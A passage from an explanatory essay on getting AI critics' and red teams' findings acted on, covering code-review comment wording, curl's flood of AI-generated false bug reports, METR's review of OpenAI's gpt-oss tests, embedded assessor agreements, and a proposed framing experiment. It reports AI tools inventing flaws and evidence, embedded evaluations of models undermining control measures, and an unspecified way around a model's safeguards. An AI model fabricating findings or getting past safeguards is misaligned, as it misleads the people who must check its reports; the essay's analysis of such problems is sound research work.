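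The debate frame is meant to produce this kind of exchange, but Sun and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often such exchanges happen.

### Rewriting a vague comment

Suppose a programmer at an online shop changes how the shop calculates refunds, and an AI critic responds: "The refund logic could be more robust. Consider handling edge cases and adding validation." The programmer can't tell whether the AI has found anything. A better comment would be:

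"Line 42 calculates the refund from the list price. In a test, a customer who paid $80 for a discounted $100 coat got $100 back. The shop will lose money whenever someone returns a discounted item. Replacing `list_price` with `amount_paid` would fix this."

The instructions for the ICLR system similarly defined a criticism as actionable if it located the problem, stated it explicitly, explained why it mattered, and gave an example of both the problem and a possible remedy. The blind comparison of revised reviews gives some support for these criteria as a whole, although it measured which reviews researchers preferred, not whether authors acted on them. The code-review studies provide more direct evidence for some of the criteria.

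| Part of the comment | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Location: line 42 | Sun and colleagues found higher rates for tools that commented on particular lines, but compared only four tools. |
| Fault: the code uses the list price | Thakkar and colleagues asked for explicit problems as part of their package, but didn't test this part separately. |
| Evidence: the $80 coat | None of the code-review studies isolated test results. Cynthia and colleagues found lower rates for comments that described "what if" situations. |
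| Consequence: the shop loses money | Cynthia and colleagues found that stating the benefit of a change raised the odds of action by about 9%. |
| Fix: use the amount paid | Cynthia and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found higher rates for comments with code. |

Including evidence has the weakest support, but it may do the most to get people to heed the AI when they should. A ready-made fix makes the AI's point easier to accept whether or not it is right, while a test result gives the programmer something to check before accepting it.

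The most common objection to AI comments was that the behaviour was intended, so the critic could also ask, "Is there a reason to refund more than the customer paid?" That question is worth adding when the AI can't tell what the programmer intended, but here the answer is fairly obvious, and asking would only make the comment longer.

Detail can also make a false finding more convincing, and an AI could invent both the line number and the $80 coat. Before posting the comment, the review system should confirm that line 42 does what the AI describes and rerun the test.

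## Getting red-team findings acted on

An engineer who gets an AI comment on their own code can often fix the fault the same afternoon. A red team's findings tend to concern a whole plan or product, so acting on one may require work from several departments or delay a launch that a senior manager has already promised. The person who reads the finding may agree with it completely but have no power to do anything about it.

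### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military ran a war game called Millennium Challenge 2002. It cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live exercises. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side, which played a hostile country in the Persian Gulf. Early in the game, his forces sank 16 American warships in a simulated surprise attack.

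The organisers refloated the ships and continued the game, but restricted what the red side could do from then on. The American side won. Van Riper stopped giving orders partway through and complained that the organisers had scripted the result. The military command in charge denied rigging the game, but its own report later acknowledged that it had constrained the red side so much that the outcome was scripted.

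The organisers had decent reasons to refloat the ships. More than 13,000 people were taking part, and many had come to practise operations that required a fleet. A surprising result in a simulation may also be partly due to the simulation's rules. But neither reason explains why the organisers then restricted what the red side could do. They could have restarted the game and also assigned someone to find out whether a real fleet would have survived.

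Van Riper's role was about as official as a red team's can be, and he doesn't seem to have lacked conviction, the usual weakness of an appointed critic. But he had no control over what happened to his result. Framing his disagreement as a debate would probably not have helped, because the sinking of 16 ships was impossible to misunderstand and the organisers still had to finish the exercise.

The UK Ministry of Defence has published guidance on red teaming since 2010 and reissued it as a handbook in 2021. The ministry treats independence as essential to red teaming, but also asks red teams to be constructive and work towards the project's overall success. A team can do both by reaching its conclusions without the planners' approval and presenting them in a way that invites an answer. It probably needs that answer more than an insider would, since outsiders often don't know why the planners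 made a particular choice.

Under the guidance, whoever commissions a red team should also support it and use its work. This is the part that went wrong in 2002, and only the commander can carry it out, however tactful the red team is.

### The steps from finding to fix

Suppose a red team tests an online shop's new customer-service chatbot and finds that it sometimes gives one customer another customer's home address. Several people then have to do things they may not want to do before the chatbot is safe.

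Someone responsible for the chatbot first has to reproduce the fault, so the wording of the report matters a lot. They have nothing to try if the red team writes only that "the chatbot leaks personal data." If the red team instead writes that "it revealed an address in 3 of 50 test conversations," they know that one clean attempt proves little. The red team can also ask whether its test setup differed from the live one. But it needs somebody with authority to give it a realistic test system and to free an engineer to investigate.

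The next decision is how severe the fault is, which depends on the likely harm and how often it will happen. If the red team gives its reasons for each separately, the shop can accept that a leaked address is dangerous but dispute how often a leak would occur. If they still disagree, a third person should preferably decide, because the manager whose launch would slip has a reason to rate the fault too low, and the red team may want its work to look important.

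A red-team finding needs a named owner. If it goes to "the chatbot team", each member can assume someone else is dealing with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that naming a safety lead helped in teams of AI agents. A red team can address its report to one person, but only that person's boss can make the fix part of their job and give them the engineers to do it.

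A red team that sets a deadline for fixing a problem can explain why the date matters, for example because a shop will open its chatbot to all customers on the first of the month. The deadline has little force unless missing it has a consequence, such as a postponed launch. Outside researchers sometimes create a consequence by telling a company when they intend to publish.

A debate frame is probably most useful when the owner writes a response, since it is meant to draw out what the owner knows. For example, the owner may know that the test system contained only invented addresses. But a busy owner can ignore even a friendly question. A rule requiring a written answer to every serious finding by a set date prevents this.

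The rule should require the owner to respond to each finding but not to agree with it, because requiring a fix every time would make people do unnecessary work whenever the red team is wrong. Someone other than the owner should read any rejections, since "we consider this unlikely" may be a sound judgement or a way to avoid dealing with the report.

Finally, somebody has to retest the chatbot after the fix, preferably the red team or another group that didn't write the fix. They should try similar conversations as well as the original ones, since an engineer may have blocked one example without fixing the cause. How the findings are worded matters little at this stage. The red team needs access to the chatbot and paid time after launch, when everybody else has moved on to other work.

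This division between framing and authority is a judgement about what each step requires. The framing experiments mostly measured what people said or decided, and they did not extend to fixing a product.

### False reports to the curl project

Checking a finding takes time even when it is false, and this became a serious problem for the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. For years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, told the technology site The Stack that the bounty had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. That is a little over $1,000 per vulnerability, a bargain for software that so many people depend on.

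AI then made it easy to write a plausible report without finding anything. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* gives Stenberg's counts from January 2026, when the project received seven submissions within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year. These numbers are small for a company with a security department, but a few maintainers had to investigate every report. Stenberg found that reporters called everything critical, so the severity labels didn't help the maintainers choose where to start.

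The maintainers first tried to change how reporters behaved. They added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the project would stop paying rewards at the end of the month. The maintainers also took the programme off HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they wrote in their notice that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", but that valid reports were still welcome.

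According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. We can't calculate a success rate from that number, because nobody could determine what share of AI-generated reports were nonsense. But the corrections show that the maintainers weren't dismissing reports just because AI was involved.

The maintainers ended up removing the reward for everyone, including careful researchers, instead of trying to sort honest reporters from dishonest ones. The project also warned that it would ban and publicly ridicule people who sent it "crap reports", which could put off a beginner who has found a real flaw but isn't sure of it. Politer reports would not have solved the maintainers' problem, because an invented flaw takes just as long to investigate when the report is courteous.

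A company that runs its own AI red team can avoid much of this by requiring the AI, or the person operating it, to reproduce each fault before anyone else has to read about it. Rewards should depend on confirmed findings, although curl's experience suggests that even this isn't enough when people can send false reports without consequence.

### An answer to every recommendation

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 is an unusually well-documented case of what happened to outside criticism. Anyone can download and retrain this model, so before releasing it, OpenAI retrained it to test how much it could help someone do serious harm in biology or cybersecurity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed those tests and reports making 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as highly urgent (METR, 2025).

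OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had refused the rest, and it published both lists with the model. OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, but by METR's figures it fully carried out eight: five of the six urgent ones and three of the other eleven.

The difference may mean that ranking the recommendations helped OpenAI decide where to spend its time. METR might also have given its highest ratings to the requests that were easiest to justify. OpenAI had accepted only recommendations it could implement within 14 business days, so the record is weak evidence of how it treats criticism that would take months to address.

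In one urgent request, METR asked for further checks on the reliability of a test of whether models can spot errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version had made models look better than they were, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. The finding was followed through to a retest, although the fault was in the test and not in the models.

METR also asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's capabilities count as "High", the level that OpenAI's safety framework treats as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. METR therefore classed the recommendation as only partly addressed. Because the exchange was in writing, outsiders can see what OpenAI declined to provide.

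METR's account is public because OpenAI allowed METR to publish it. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the account for approval, and OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### What embedded assessors may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with employee-like access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the team's six members got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

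OpenAI announced its first arrangements on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, are also taking part.

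OpenAI's terms for assessors are narrower than what it promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

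Restrictions on what employees can say also limit what a debate frame can achieve. Employees who need permission to talk won't share what they know, even if an assessor seems very open to other views.

The agreements differ in what the assessors can publish as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
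|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Two public reports | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
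| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

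Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company can ask assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense when a report would reveal a weakness that OpenAI hasn't fixed. It does more harm when the finding concerns a model OpenAI is about to release, because the public would learn of the problem only after the decision to release the model. Setting a fixed maximum delay and stating the reason for any delay in the report would reduce that risk.

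Even so, assessors now have more rights than under the sample contract in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required the company's written approval before any publication. They may have had to bargain for those rights. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what auditors published, and that negotiations over editorial restrictions lasted until October.

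Even when a reviewer has the right to publish, readers may not get enough evidence to judge its conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the table, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It explained that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions, but readers have to take much of what METR concluded on trust.

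People inside the company can see more than the public can, and they have to fix the problems. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, and can also take disputes there. This may do more to get a finding acted on than a public report with the evidence removed, because the committee oversees the people who would have to make the change. But the terms Transluce lists don't require OpenAI to answer each finding in writing, and the smaller gpt-oss review set a better example in that respect.

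The assessors' independence also depends on money and on who selects them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI can reasonably screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, though a company could also use this power to keep out an awkward critic.

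### Whether findings have changed a release

The best-documented effect of outside criticism is on how companies test their models and report the results. OpenAI says feedback from outside reviewers changed its final tests of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), which presents the results of those tests, reports that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The reviewers therefore had some influence on the evidence behind the decision, but nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI would have decided differently without their feedback.

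METR's criticism of Anthropic in early 2026 had a similar effect. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development, but METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the responses counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Because the model was already in use, the criticism could improve the argument for releasing it but not the original decision.

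METR and Anthropic disagreed again later in the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Crossing a threshold is meant to trigger a response, so a company that decides for itself whether it has crossed one can delay that response without rejecting a finding.

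A finding clearly changed a release in June 2026, but only after the government intervened. Mike Masnick, writing for the technology site Techdirt, reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told the US government about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. The government imposed export controls, and on June 12 Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, reported that the models returned on July 1.

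The wording of Amazon's warning probably mattered much less than who received it. The outcome is also poor evidence that the warning deserved to be heeded, because once the government had acted, Anthropic had to comply whether or not it thought the flaw justified withdrawing both models.

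## Testing whether a framing improves decisions

If engineers act on more of an AI critic's comments after a company changes how they are framed, some of the extra comments may be wrong. To find out whether decisions improved, the company has to count separately how many right and wrong comments engineers act on, and decide how much each outcome matters.

### What a frame is worth

A simple formula gives the value of a frame:

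V = pN·h·B − (1 − p)N·f·C

N is the number of critiques, and p is the share that are right. People act on a share h of the right critiques and gain B each time. They also act on a share f of the wrong ones and lose C each time. For software, B might be the damage a fix prevents, and C the hours spent changing code that already worked.

The figures in this example are invented. An AI critic makes 100 comments, 60 of them right, and B and C are both 1.

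| Invented example | Disagreement frame | Debate frame |
|---|---|---|
| Right critiques acted on | 30 of 60 (h = 50%) | 39 of 60 (h = 65%) |
| Wrong critiques acted on | 8 of 40 (f = 20%) | 18 of 40 (f = 45%) |
| Value | 30 − 8 = 22 | 39 − 18 = 21 |

With the debate frame, engineers act on 57 comments instead of 38, but the company ends up slightly worse off. They fix nine more real faults and make ten more needless changes, so the debate frame is better only if the harm from a needless change (C) is less than 0.9 times the benefit of fixing a real fault (B).

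That condition will often hold for serious findings. Missing a fault that exposes customers' passwords is much worse than losing an afternoon to a false alarm. For comments about variable names, a needless change may do about as much harm as a useful one does good. So a company could reasonably use one frame for security findings and another for minor ones.

The answer also depends on how often the critic is right. If B and C are equal and people respond at the same rates, the debate frame leads to better decisions when more than 62.5% of the critiques are right.

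If the engineers acted on every comment without reading any, the value would be 60 − 40 = 20, one point less than with the debate frame.

The formula leaves out the time people spend replying to critiques and checking the ones they reject, so a careful company would subtract the value of that time too.

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

A frame can change how well people tell right critiques from wrong ones, and how readily they accept critiques of any kind. Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that check other AIs' recommendations. It describes discrimination (d′) as how far apart sound and flawed work look to the checker. The criterion (c) is where the checker draws the line between them.

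Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use these formulas for people who receive advice from AI:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In the invented example, 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −0.842 under the disagreement frame, so d′ is 0.84. Under the debate frame, 65% becomes 0.385 and 45% becomes −0.126, so d′ falls to 0.51. At a d′ of 0, people would act on wrong critiques as often as right ones.

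The criterion falls from 0.42 to −0.13. A positive value means that people lean towards rejecting critiques, and a negative value means that they lean towards accepting them. The engineers have therefore become more willing to accept critiques but worse at choosing which ones to accept.

The engineers' greater willingness to act on critiques did no harm by itself. If d′ had stayed at 0.84 while h rose to 65%, they would have acted on about 32% of the wrong critiques, and the value would have risen to 26. The company is worse off because the engineers also became less able to tell right critiques from wrong ones.

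Real data show how much willingness alone can matter. Berger and colleagues analysed about 41,800 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People who had first disagreed with an AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Using pairs of people who had worked without AI, Berger and colleagues then simulated a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles the disagreement. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong.

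On those averages, d′ is about 0.43 for people taking advice and 0.48 for the second person, a small difference. With B and C equal, the formula gives values of about 13 for advice and 24 for the second opinion. Nearly all of that gain comes from accepting the AI's answer more often, which helps because the AI was right in about 62 of every 100 disagreements. The second opinion was more accurate in all ten datasets, but it required another person in 22% to 49% of cases.

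People can also get better at telling sound advice from flawed advice. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while students who only had to choose accepted 65%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted sound suggestions (86% with written reasons, 81% without). These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, of about 1.31 with written reasons and 0.49 without.

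Many of the reasons were thin. When students accepted suggestions that cited invented research, they gave reasons such as "extra evidence always nice". Having to write a reason may have helped mainly by slowing people down, but the effect is large enough that a team testing a debate frame should consider testing written reasons too.

### Measuring reliance on AI

Researchers who study AI advice use the term "appropriate reliance" for something close to warranted heeding. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it. Some studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Those rates don't show whether people were right to do so, and neither does asking people how much they trust the AI.

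Ten of the studies used two measures very similar to h and f. Relative AI reliance, which corresponds to h, is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI is wrong, so 1 minus relative self-reliance corresponds to f.

These measures count only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance when the two already agree. For example, if an engineer was already about to restore a missing payment check when the AI pointed out that it was missing, a simple count of fixes would wrongly credit the AI's comment.

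A test therefore has to record what people would have done without the critique. Raees and Papangelis found that in 20 of the 22 studies, people decided first, then saw the AI's advice and decided again. But people may defend their first answer because they have written it down. This is less of a problem in code review, where programmers have usually committed themselves already by submitting the code.

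*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even these measures can mislead, because they treat a close call the same as an obvious mistake. The paper instead measures how much value people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

A simplified version of their method splits the engineers' losses in the invented example into two parts: losses from acting on too few critiques and losses from picking the wrong ones. Perfect engineers would act on only the 60 right critiques, for a value of 60. With the debate frame, the real engineers act on 57. The value would be 57 if all of those were right, so they lose only 3 points by acting on too few and another 36 by picking the wrong ones. With the disagreement frame, they lose 22 points by acting on too few and 16 by picking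 the wrong ones. A manager who only counted the critiques acted on would think the debate frame had nearly solved the problem.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school entrance questions with help from an AI. People relied on the AI too much, as the original researchers had suspected, but this hurt their results much less than misjudging which of its answers to accept. Telling them to be more sceptical in general would therefore probably not have helped much.

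### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same AI findings in both frames and recorded which findings were correct. Tsai and Bendersky measured how much information people shared with human senders, and the later experiments with AI varied things other than the frame.

One experiment used a fairly similar design. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, asked 893 people in the United States to write notes adding context to political posts. GPT-4 then argued against each note, supported it or restated it, and the researchers told about half the participants that a human expert had written this feedback. Being told this did not significantly change how much participants used the feedback.

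But the three kinds of feedback had different content, so this wasn't a test of framing. The researchers also measured how much people used the feedback by comparing its meaning with that of their revised notes, so someone who received a restatement of their own note and changed nothing could score highly. The researchers didn't check whether the notes were accurate.

A better test would independently vary whether the critic is an AI or a human and whether the comment uses a debate or a disagreement frame, giving four conditions. Suppose teams of three engineers review changes to an online shop's code. The disagreement version of a comment could open with "I disagree with merging this change" and end with "It shouldn't go in as it stands." The debate version could open with "Let's debate whether to merge this change" and end with "What is the case for merging it?" The text in between, including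 the fault, the evidence and the proposed fix, would be identical.

Some of the critiques have to be wrong, and teams must not be able to tell which ones from the wording. The researchers could give half the teams code in which nothing stops the shop from charging a customer twice, and the other half code in which a separate service blocks the second charge. The same comment about double charges would then be right for the first group and wrong for the second.

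Engineers who maintain similar systems should check every pairing of comment and code beforehand. Tao and colleagues checked 152 of their AI-written suggestions and found five that weren't what they intended, including one that was meant to be sound but pointed to a writing problem the draft didn't have.

Each team would go through these steps:

1. Every engineer privately decides whether to merge the change and estimates the chance that it contains a serious fault.
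2. The team reads the critique and discusses it in a text chat. Each member has one relevant fact that the others lack, such as what the separate service does.
3. Every engineer privately makes the same decision and estimate again.
4. The team changes the code or leaves it alone.

The private estimates measure belief change, which should count as an improvement only if beliefs move towards the truth. The chat measures information sharing, because researchers can count how many privately held facts came up. The final code measures action, and software tests should determine whether the fault is gone, however the team fixed it.

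A framing could easily produce one of these three outcomes without the others. A debate frame might get everybody to share what they know without changing the code, which would be the right result if the critique was wrong. If engineers change the code while privately thinking that the critic is mistaken, they have probably just given in. In a trial that recorded only the final code, giving in would count as a success whenever the critique was right.

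The critic shouldn't reply during the discussion, so that its content stays identical under each framing, and the engineers should know this in advance. The trial would therefore test the opening of a conflict, not a full exchange with an AI that can change its assessment.

The human and AI conditions would differ only in the name on the comment. This involves some deception, which the researchers would have to explain to participants afterwards. They should also ask whether participants believed the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), the experiment that Hedrih reported, 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. The researchers should also ask how open the critic seemed to opposing views. If the debate frame doesn't make an AI seem more open, a lack of further effects would be little test of Tsai and Bendersky's explanation.

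With enough money, the researchers could add a plain version that gives only the finding. If the debate frame improves decisions more than the disagreement frame does, but no more than the plain version, companies could drop the hostile opening without replacing it.

### How many teams the trial needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in h from 50% to 65%. They use the usual 5% significance threshold and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of people needed for each frame is:

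n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two yes-or-no answers. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference requires roughly four times as many people.

This calculation assumes that each person answers once about a correct critique, independently of the others. People who have just discussed the same code don't answer independently. If one engineer persuades the other two, their three answers contain less information than answers from three engineers who hadn't talked to each other.

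The intra-team correlation, or ICC, measures how alike teammates' answers are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' to 1 for identical. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the correction for groups of m people:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

For teams of three and an ICC of 0.2, this is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. The trial then needs about 234 people, or 78 teams, for each frame. The formula assumes equal team sizes. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, it works for yes-or-no outcomes as well as averages.

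The ICC of 0.2 is a guess. The health-education guide gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for teaching programmes and clinical sites, but three people arguing about one piece of code probably end up more alike than people who share a programme or site. At an ICC of 0.5, the trial would need 112 teams for each frame. If each team gives only one joint answer, as it does when it changes the code, the ICC is effectively 1 and the trial would need 167 teams for each frame. The researchers could plan for 78 teams per frame if their main outcome is what each engineer privately decides, but they would then have much less power to detect a difference in what teams do.

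With 78 teams in each of the four conditions, the trial would need 312 teams and 936 engineers. By comparison, Chiang and colleagues had 120 groups for five conditions. Even 312 teams would be too few to show that the frame works differently for AI and human critics. Detecting that difference would take roughly 160 teams in each condition if the frame raised h by 15 percentage points for one kind of critic and not at all for the other. A sensible first trial might use only the AI critic, with 156 teams in total.

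The researchers also need enough wrong critiques. Detecting a rise in f from 20% to 30% would take about 291 people per frame, even before the correction for teams. Having each engineer judge several critiques would help, but one person's answers also tend to be similar. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests simulating the trial when simple corrections may be unreliable, such as with small samples.

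A company that compares frames on its own work will usually have far less data. With 100 independent decisions under each frame, the invented 0.33 fall in d′ would have a standard error of about 0.38, so it could easily be due to chance, and the difference between values of 22 and 21 would be meaningless.

### Warning signs in everyday use

Most companies won't run a trial like this, but they can watch for signs that a frame is making people more agreeable without improving their decisions. The most obvious sign is that engineers act on more of the AI's comments while just as many faults reach customers. This could have another cause, such as riskier projects that quarter, so the company should check whether the extra changes were needed.

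Very fast acceptance is another sign. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, among students who only had to choose, those who accepted all eight suggestions took a median of 53 seconds, while the rest took 121. Required explanations can also become a formality. Some students correctly rejected every flawed suggestion but wrote "Not really necessary" each time. That reason could apply to any comment, so it is poor evidence that they weighed each one.

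Growing confidence is not good evidence that a framing improves decisions. In one study reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice raised people's confidence by 46 points on a 100-point scale when nothing was at stake, while their accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points. They also became less willing to withhold judgment. If the members of a team stop answering "I'm not sure" to an AI's findings, they may have learned a lot or they may have stopped checking.

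Higher overall accuracy can also hide a failure to catch the AI's errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by only 5.3 where the AI was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. People had mostly become better at following the AI, which would not protect them if the AI got worse.

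A company can estimate p, h and f by auditing a random sample of old comments. The sample should include comments that engineers rejected, because a company that reviews only completed fixes will never find the correct warnings it ignored. Someone who knows the code but not what the engineers decided should judge whether each comment was right. If the auditor samples equal numbers of accepted and rejected comments, the company must weight the results by how common each kind is. It should also repeat the audit when it changes the AI model, since a framing that helped when 80% of the critiques were right may do harm if the new model is right only half the time.
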